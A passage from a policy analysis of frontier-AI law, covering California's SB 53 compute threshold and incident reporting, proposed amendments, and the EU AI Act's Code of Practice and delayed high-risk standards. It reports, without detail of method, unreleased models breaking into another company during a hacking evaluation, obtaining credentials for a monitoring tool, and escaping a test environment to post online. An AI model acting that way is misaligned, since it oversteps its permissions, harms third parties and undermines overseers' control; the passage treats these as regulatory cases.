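The category for a model that deceives its own developer comes closest to covering the episode, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The models also obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools, which looks like a step towards subverting its controls. But to report the episode under this category, OpenAI would have had to conclude that the models used deception, that the law's exception for tests did not apply, and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.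 A company that preferred not to report could have disputed any of these points, though a cautious one might have accepted them.

SB 53 can apply to a model used only internally, because the law defines a frontier model by its training, not its release. An unreleased model that injured someone could therefore still cause a reportable incident. But the law requires a public report on a model only when the developer releases it, so OpenAI had not yet had to publish anything about models still in testing.

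The harm requirement was therefore enough to exclude the intrusion. Even if both models had been trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, OpenAI would have had no clear duty to report it. The compute threshold leaves a separate gap, because SB 53 would not apply if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped and injured someone. Lowering the threshold would fix only that gap.

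### Whether the EU AI Act covered it

OpenAI also told the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, about the intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the EU's AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) is more doubtful that this incident was reportable, and reports that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion.

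The disagreement is probably about how the Act treats unreleased models. Its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and it is unclear how far they extend to one that exists only in a laboratory. The two views may be compatible. Two models took part, so the incident could have been reportable because of one even if the rules did not cover the other. In that case, a later break-in by an unreleased model acting alone might go unreported.

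OpenAI's notice to the AI Office doesn't show that European law required one, because a company may report out of caution, especially when it has already told the public. The possible gaps in the two laws also differ. California's law covers unreleased models but applies only after serious harm, while the problem with the European law seems to be that it may not cover unreleased models.

### Counting training operations

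Engineers estimate the compute for a model's main training run with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. For each training token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

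That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in California and New York. The table adds a smaller and a larger model. The costs are based on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a round number used only for comparison.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Chip rental | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
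| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | $9 million | No | No |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | $33 million | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | $167 million | Yes | Yes |

The formula covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, and SB 53 counts those operations too. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model could use three times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations, still just under the California threshold.

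The number of operations needed for a given ability also falls as developers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about fifteen months, so cutting a legal threshold tenfold offsets roughly fifteen months of efficiency gains.

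This calculation assumes that a new method helps small training runs as much as large ones, and many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method saves almost nothing at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A developer with little compute would then get much less than the sixfold gain. I expect this to matter little to the first year of the calculation, which stays within a factor of six of the starting point, and more to forecasts of several years.

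### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish stated that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Until then, this had only been suspected outside the company. The same day Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. He thought a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article.

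The figures include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a framework, but the law's duties don't cover many of the models its customers use.

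Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also accepted that publishing the figures hurt Anthropic competitively. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would cover more of its own products. Still, it already prepares the documents such a rule would require, so covering a few more models would be less of a burden for it than for a newcomer.

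### When a proxy departs from its purpose

Lawyers call what is happening to the threshold misspecification. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the paper that recounted how a 1992 law on digital tape missed the MP3 player, borrows the term from AI research. When programmers reward a system for a measurable proxy, such as points in a game, it often collects the points without doing the task. Legislatures also write rules around proxies. If the drafting is careless or the technology changes, the proxy stops tracking the rule's purpose, and people can comply while the harm continues.

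How to fix a compute threshold depends on what the legislature wants it to cover. If it wants to cover every model above some fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. At a sixfold improvement each year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 operations in about two and a half years. On the table's assumptions, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups could afford. If the legislature instead wants to cover only the few developers at the frontier, the threshold has to follow their largest training runs, which could grow or shrink.

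For several years, a single compute threshold could cover both the most dangerous models and the most expensive ones, because they were the same models. SB 53's drafters did not have to choose between regulating by danger and regulating by cost, but Anthropic's figures suggest that future drafters will.

### A lower threshold

Moving the threshold to 10^25 is the simplest change, since it replaces one number and keeps the same method of measurement. It would have covered the 200-billion-parameter model in the table and would match the European figure.

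David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later made that comparison look weak, at least for Claude. A few very large models may use 10^27 operations, but a threshold set only for those would miss most of a leading developer's releases.

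Sacks's worry about small companies is better founded. A tenfold cut in the compute threshold would lower the price of the smallest covered training run from roughly $140 million to $14 million. But Anthropic proposed the lower threshold only for large developers, and SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Legislators raised that revenue minimum while narrowing the bill in 2025, according to the California Assembly analysis. If they keep it, most of the companies Sacks wants to protect would have very few duties under the law.

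### Spending by the developer

A trigger based on what a company spends would not become outdated in the same way. As training has become more efficient, developers have mostly kept spending and bought more capability. Spending also includes failed experiments and the generation of artificial training data, which a count of operations for one model leaves out. For this reason, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of any single training run has become a poor guide.

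California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, uses such a test. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to frontier research, and would make them wait before using a new model for that research. A "very large frontier developer" is one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months, including compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

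The second condition also relies on the compute threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but warn that this condition counts only spending on models above 10^25. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion in a year, including $900 million on models below that size. Only the other $600 million counts, so the company falls outside the rule. A covered company could also do its research with models under 10^25, which the waiting period does not affect, or leave some of the work to start-ups. *Analyzing SB 27* recommends removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

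Without the second condition, the bill would have to define "frontier" research some other way or cover any company that spends $1 billion on AI of any kind. A spending test also misses capable developers that spend little. The California Report had made the same point about company size in general, using DeepSeek as its example.

### Capability and loss

Compute is a proxy for capability, so a law could try to measure capability directly. Executive Order 14110 included a general definition based on capability, but a court would need something more exact than "high levels of performance". Two candidate numerical measures emerged in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were debating how to slow development if safety work fell behind. Neither company proposed them as statutory triggers, but the debate shows how each might fail as one.

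Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number, and a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit, chiefly that it omits what reinforcement learning adds.

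OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. 机器之心 sets their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that applied to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan added that a developer could make its loss look worse without losing much business, since customers don't choose models by their loss. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. SB 53 at least avoids that incentive, because it counts the operations from both stages.

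The capability score is harder to fake. A company that wants a lower score has to release a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. But the score depends on how testers set up the model. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. If a model scored above a legal limit in one setup and below it in another, there would be an argument about which setup should count. A high general score also does not show that a model can do any particular dangerous thing.

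Kaplan would combine loss, as an early warning, with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the company would have access to unreleased models. This proposal seems better suited to deciding what a regulator should examine than which companies the law should cover, since a company needs to know whether it is covered before it admits the evaluators.

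### Why compute remains useful

The intrusion is a good argument for keeping a compute threshold in the law. OpenAI's models broke out during an evaluation of their hacking ability. A capability threshold would have applied only after such an evaluation produced a result, and by then the models were inside another company's systems. A compute threshold can apply from the start of training, so the law can require secure test environments and monitoring before there is a model to test.

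A compute threshold also lets a university group or a start-up show that it is exempt without hiring anyone to run biology or hacking tests. The California Report's suggestion to use compute as a first filter still holds after Anthropic's disclosure, but the specific number used as the threshold does not.

The harm from an outdated threshold depends on who can change it. New York made an office within its Department of Financial Services responsible for updating definitions (according to the accounting firm KPMG, 2026), while California's Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also includes a power to change thresholds.

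A compute threshold adds little to incident reporting rules, because a model that has broken into another company has already shown the ability that compute was supposed to predict. A legislature could keep the threshold for duties that apply before an incident and drop it for reporting. Small developers would then have to report too, but only if their models did something serious, and a report costs far less than a safety programme.

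### The attempts to amend SB 53

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen the law on 21 August 2026. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

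This definition would remove the main obstacle that arose in July, because it does not require an injury or a billion dollars of damage. But it fits that one incident rather closely. The day before announcing the intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED. Posting to a public site does not necessarily bypass anyone's security, so the definition might not cover that escape. It also would not clearly cover a model that tampered only with its own developer's systems.

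*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the suspicion that OpenAI's request would also hold back its competitors. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, observed that large companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than their rivals. OpenAI described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The suspicion may be correct about OpenAI's motive and still be a weak objection to the proposal, since a company that can't afford to contain a model able to break into other companies probably shouldn't be training one.

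Senator Wiener argued that Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower law. Eight of California's members of Congress had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Wiener's case is strong on incident reporting, because SB 1047 required a report when an incident raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred, and the July intrusion arguably raised that risk. His case is weaker on the compute threshold, because SB 1047 used the same 10^26 operations and added a minimum cost of $100 million. If McCandlish is right about the size of OpenAI's models, SB 1047 would not have covered them either.

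OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, leaving almost no time for a bill. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include independent testing during and after training, wider incident reporting and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also set baseline standards for "all AI developers", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Read literally, that would abandon the narrow scope that a trigger is supposed to provide. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

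On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, place independent evaluators inside frontier companies, revise the rules on critical safety incidents and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Its main restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so it is narrower than the wording of the November recommendations. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. They have not yet voted on it. If AB 1 passes with a fixed threshold of 10^25 and efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched by one trained below the new threshold by the spring of 2028.

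## The EU AI Act: rules passed before their technical definitions

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, already contains the threshold of 10^25 operations that AB 1 would bring to California. Many of the Act's technical terms were still undefined at that point. Legislators expected other people to define them later, both for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. A group of independent experts finished a detailed text for the models in nine months, but the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready in time, and the EU postponed those rules by a year or more.

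### Systemic risk and the duties attached to it

The EU AI Act targets "systemic risk" from general-purpose models. As *Article 55* uses the term, it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models that can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

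High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2025 might no longer qualify in 2028 because better models had overtaken it, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The definition also includes no figure for harm, such as the 50 deaths in SB 53. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but creates no duties, gives examples of risks, including models that copy themselves, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy.

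The trigger is more precise. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California has no such power, so a very efficient model trained with few operations could fall outside SB 53 but still be covered by the AI Act. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states block it.

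Whether the threshold should go up or down is less obvious. In California, the worry is that 10^26 misses frontier models. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice worried that 10^25 would soon cover far too many models. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, whereas they had written their rules for about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission to update the number, look at measures of capability, and give companies a quick way to show that a model above the threshold was not at the frontier. Both worries can be justified, since a compute threshold can catch many ordinary models and still miss an unusually efficient one.

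A company whose model qualifies has four duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the Act rather vague about how to assess and mitigate risks. Article 55 required developers to test their models but did not specify which dangers to test for, how thorough the tests had to be or what result should stop a release.

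### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

The Act provided for a code of practice to fill these gaps. In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts from academia, industry and policy as the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the text. Companies, civil society groups and governments commented on each version. EOC's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports that the chairs planned to discuss the first draft with nearly 1,000 stakeholders. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The duties began to apply three weeks later.

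The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a safety framework like those leading companies had already published, but specifies the contents in much more detail. For each risk it identifies, a company must normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the company can't show that the risks are acceptable, it may not proceed with the model. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests that testing teams need at least 20 business days for most risks.

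Companies still choose where to set their tiers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a request that they define tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the corresponding measure in the final Code does not. A common scale would have let a regulator compare the companies' differently worded biological thresholds, though nobody had a good one in 2025.

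### How the list of risks changed

The dispute over the Code was mostly about which risks every company would have to assess. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the November draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Another firm, A&O Shearman, noted that signatories would have to base their risk assessments on this list.

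In December the drafters folded automated AI research into loss of control, which left five risks. They also published the considerations they had used to choose them. Some came from the legal definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it would arrive quickly or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause it. The rest were practical, such as whether a model's developer could assess the risk. Large-scale illegal discrimination remained one of the five until March, when the drafters moved it to an optional list.

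| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
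| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Mandatory | Optional | Company must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |
| Privacy, child abuse material, intimate images made without consent | Not among the six | Company must consider them | Optional | Company must consider them and decide whether they are systemic |

The final Code makes fundamental rights only partly voluntary, although they are often described as voluntary. Every signatory must search for systemic risks across five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. The signatory then decides which of the risks it has found are systemic, except for the four mandatory risks, which always count as systemic.

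Suppose a developer finds that its new model rates job applicants lower when they write in a minority dialect. The developer must put discrimination on its initial list of risks, then decide whether the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities". It can answer no, because much weaker models have the same bias. The Code then requires nothing further on discrimination, since its requirements for evaluation, tiers and safeguards don't apply. A more cautious developer could reach the opposite conclusion from the same test result.

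### The objections

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), contains the most detailed criticism of the March change. CDT pointed out that the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and allows the Commission to write its own rules if technical standards neglect those rights. CDT argued that it would be strange to accept the same neglect in a code. It also disputed the change's factual premise, citing research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English than smaller ones, even though they understood the dialect better. If that holds generally, some discrimination gets worse as capability grows.

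The drafters had already argued that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT examined those laws. The Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to finished systems, not the models inside them, and the maker of a hiring tool can do little about bias that comes from another developer's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case. These rules cover parts of the problem, but CDT was right that they leave the model's developer with few duties concerning bias.

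Civil society groups also objected, in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the draft had downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without consent.

The politicians who had negotiated the Act were angrier. Seven members of the European Parliament, all lead negotiators on the Act for the Parliament or their political groups, signed a letter to the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that a minister who had negotiated for the governments also signed it. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) says that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of the deal. One of the seven members, Kim van Sparrentak, complained of "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" (Dutch News, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*,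 2025). Fortune (2025) adds that American companies had increased their lobbying and that the signatories suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration. The lobbying explains their suspicion, but doesn't show that it caused the change.

In December 2024, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) criticised the first list because it would draw resources away from risks with better evidence. Discrimination is among the best documented harms of AI, so the March draft probably made this problem worse from Hugging Face's point of view. Meta objected that the final Code went beyond the Act, while legislators said the drafters had cut the Act down. Both could be partly right, since the Code has detailed procedures for a short list of dangers.

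Keeping a risk on the mandatory list also drew criticism. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* called it "risky" to address election interference through a code, because the company would have so much discretion over whether manipulation had reached the required level.

### Who signed and what signing does

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code when the duties began to apply in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

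Signing the Code is voluntary, but the four duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories also get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing does not give them immunity, and the Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow a European harmonised standard. Codes serve only until such a standard exists.

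Refusing to sign the Code could therefore backfire on a company that wants a short list of risks. The Commission would assess the company directly against the Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights. It could then ask about discrimination without first having to address the Code's distinction between mandatory and other risks.

The Code also required more of OpenAI, one of its signatories, than the company's own policy did. Three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, the Code made large-scale manipulation a risk that signatories must cover.

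### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office had no power to punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct problems and have a model withdrawn (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far above the maximum for a violation of SB 53. The Commission can evaluate models before their release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

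The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, every general-purpose provider that received one had to answer it, and those whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints, including from companies that build products on other firms' models.

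*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but they came four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. People dispute whether the Act covers that incident. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

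Staffing is an obvious weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and much higher pay. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Without that ability, the AI Office can tell whether a company filed a report but has to trust much of what it contains.

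### High-risk uses and the missing standards

The Act also regulates AI systems that are risky because of what people use them for. These are either systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services, or AI inside products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. Companies that supply these systems must make them accurate, robust and open to human oversight, among other duties.

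The legislators wrote these duties broadly in the text published by the Council of the EU, and intended harmonised standards to supply the detail. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it, but the law presumes that those that do have met the duties it covers. Manufacturers of toys and lifts have used harmonised standards this way for decades.

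This time the standards were late. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline in April 2025, but by late 2025 it was clear that companies would not have them by 2 August 2026, when the rules for listed uses were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes firms' concern about that date.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which carries the EU institutions' announcement of 7 May 2026, gives the missing standards as the reason for postponing the law. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, gives the same reason. Neither explains what delayed the standards, but the nature of the work suggests some likely causes. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act was final, so the committees began with a text that was still changing.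 They work by consensus among national delegations, which is slow even for familiar products, and they were also dealing with an unfamiliar kind of question. Engineers can agree on how much current may leak from a kettle because they know what current does to a human body. But how often a hiring tool may reject a good candidate is partly a question of fairness, which an engineering committee has no special authority to settle.

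The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, it was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for listed uses.

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
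| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the new bans. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also widened the AI Office's enforcement role.

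### What a hiring firm can learn from the Act

The Act's accuracy requirement shows why companies wanted the standards. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and suppliers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use.

Suppose a firm that sells software for screening job applications tests it on 1,000 past applications, 100 of which experienced recruiters consider suitable. The software shortlists 120 people, including 80 of the suitable ones. It is right about those 80 and about the 860 unsuitable people it rejected, which is 94 per cent of all the applications.

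The software's overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time. On the same results, the software scores 80 per cent if judged by how many suitable people it finds, and 67 per cent if judged by how many people on its shortlist are suitable. If the suitable applicants were 50 men and 50 women, and the software found 45 of the men and 35 of the women, the 80 per cent score would break down into 90 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women.

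| The firm's question | What the Act tells it | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply? | Yes, because recruitment is a listed use | Very little |
| What must it report? | Its accuracy and the measure it used | Which measure a regulator would accept |
| How accurate must the software be? | "Appropriate" for its purpose | Whether 80 per cent is enough, and whether a gap between men and women makes it too low |
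| What must human oversight achieve? | A person must be able to understand the output and override it | Whether a recruiter must look at the rejected applications too |

The last question matters in practice because a recruiter who sees only the shortlist can override any decision on it but will never notice the 20 suitable people the software wrongly rejected. If the firm makes recruiters read all 880 rejections, the software will save its customers little time.

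A standard could settle much of this by specifying which measures to report, how to choose the test applications and when to break results down by group. It probably could not set one minimum score, because a tool for shortlisting shop assistants needs a different one from a tool for choosing surgeons. The firm, and eventually a court, would still have to decide some of what counts as "appropriate". But a firm that had followed an agreed method would at least have a defence, whereas without a standard it has to invent the method and hope that the regulator agrees.

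Postponing the rules was a reasonable response to this uncertainty, but there were alternatives. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself when standards fall short. Legislators could also have applied the duties a year before allowing fines, as they did for general-purpose models. Hiring firms would then have had to start measuring and reporting in August 2026, and regulators would have learned from the results what "appropriate" could sensibly mean. Instead, job applicants must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection, although existing law on discrimination and data protection still applies to them.

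### Why the Code was ready and the standards were not

Both halves of the Act left the detail until after the vote, so that timing can't explain the difference between them. The Code's drafters had several advantages. They were a small group of appointed experts who could decide on a text after hearing objections, while a standards committee has to get its members to agree. They wrote for perhaps fifteen companies, several of which had already published safety frameworks they could use as rough drafts. The standards had to work for hiring software, border control and medical devices, and makers of hiring software had produced nothing as close to a usable rule.

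Enforcement was also easier to organise for general-purpose models, because one office in Brussels supervises them. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, which created a problem that finished standards would not have solved. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be.

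The Code's example supports preparing definitions early, since much of the material it drew on existed before the Act passed. But it also shows a risk of such work. The drafters could move quickly partly because they did not need everyone's consent, and the critics of the March draft objected to this.

When the drafters made it optional for developers to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, they relied on the rest of the Act, particularly its chapters on AI systems, to deal with it. Those chapters were due to apply to hiring tools in August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them to December 2027. For those sixteen months, a developer can decide that bias in its model is not a systemic risk, and a firm that builds a hiring tool on the model has no duty under the Act's high-risk rules to look for it. The drafters could not have foreseen this gap in March 2025, eight months before the Commission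 proposed the delay, but it seriously weakens any argument that a harm can safely be removed from one list because another law will cover it.

### Did the drafters rewrite the legislators' choice?

One argument for the drafters is that the legislators themselves limited systemic risk to risks "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. They also asked for a code that would identify the type and nature of those risks, so somebody had to apply the limit. If every harm that a widely used model can cause counted as systemic, the words "specific to" would be meaningless, and a company with a fixed number of skilled testers would spread their time thinly across harms ranging from pandemics to rude answers. Also, only the model's developer is well placed to prevent a bioweapon, whereas an employer can check its own hiring decisions for bias.

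The legislators later banned AI systems that produce child abuse material or intimate images without consent, two of the harms that civil society had wanted on the mandatory list. This unintentionally gave the drafters some support, because the ban was a rule about systems, which they had said was the better approach. But the ban did not come until December 2026, and CDT could fairly reply that the images existed in the meantime.

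The case against the drafters is that they changed the list of mandatory risks when the Act had not changed. Large-scale discrimination was mandatory in the December 2024 draft and optional in the March 2025 draft. If the same words can support both lists, the drafters were choosing between two defensible readings of the law, and their choice affected whom it would protect. Their treatment of manipulation also suggests a choice. A strict reading of "specific to" might have excluded manipulation too, since weak models can also write propaganda, but the drafters kept it. They could answer that greater capability improves persuasion more clearly than it worsens bias, but that factual claim is disputed, and the Act did not settle it.

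The negotiators' letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from only seven members of the Parliament, and a court would give more weight to the text that the Parliament and the governments adopted than to what some negotiators remember intending. The legislators could have put discrimination in an article, but they put it in a recital and left the list to others. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara eventually welcomed the final Code as a "compromise" that gave a first level of protection, but doubted how well it would work in practice.

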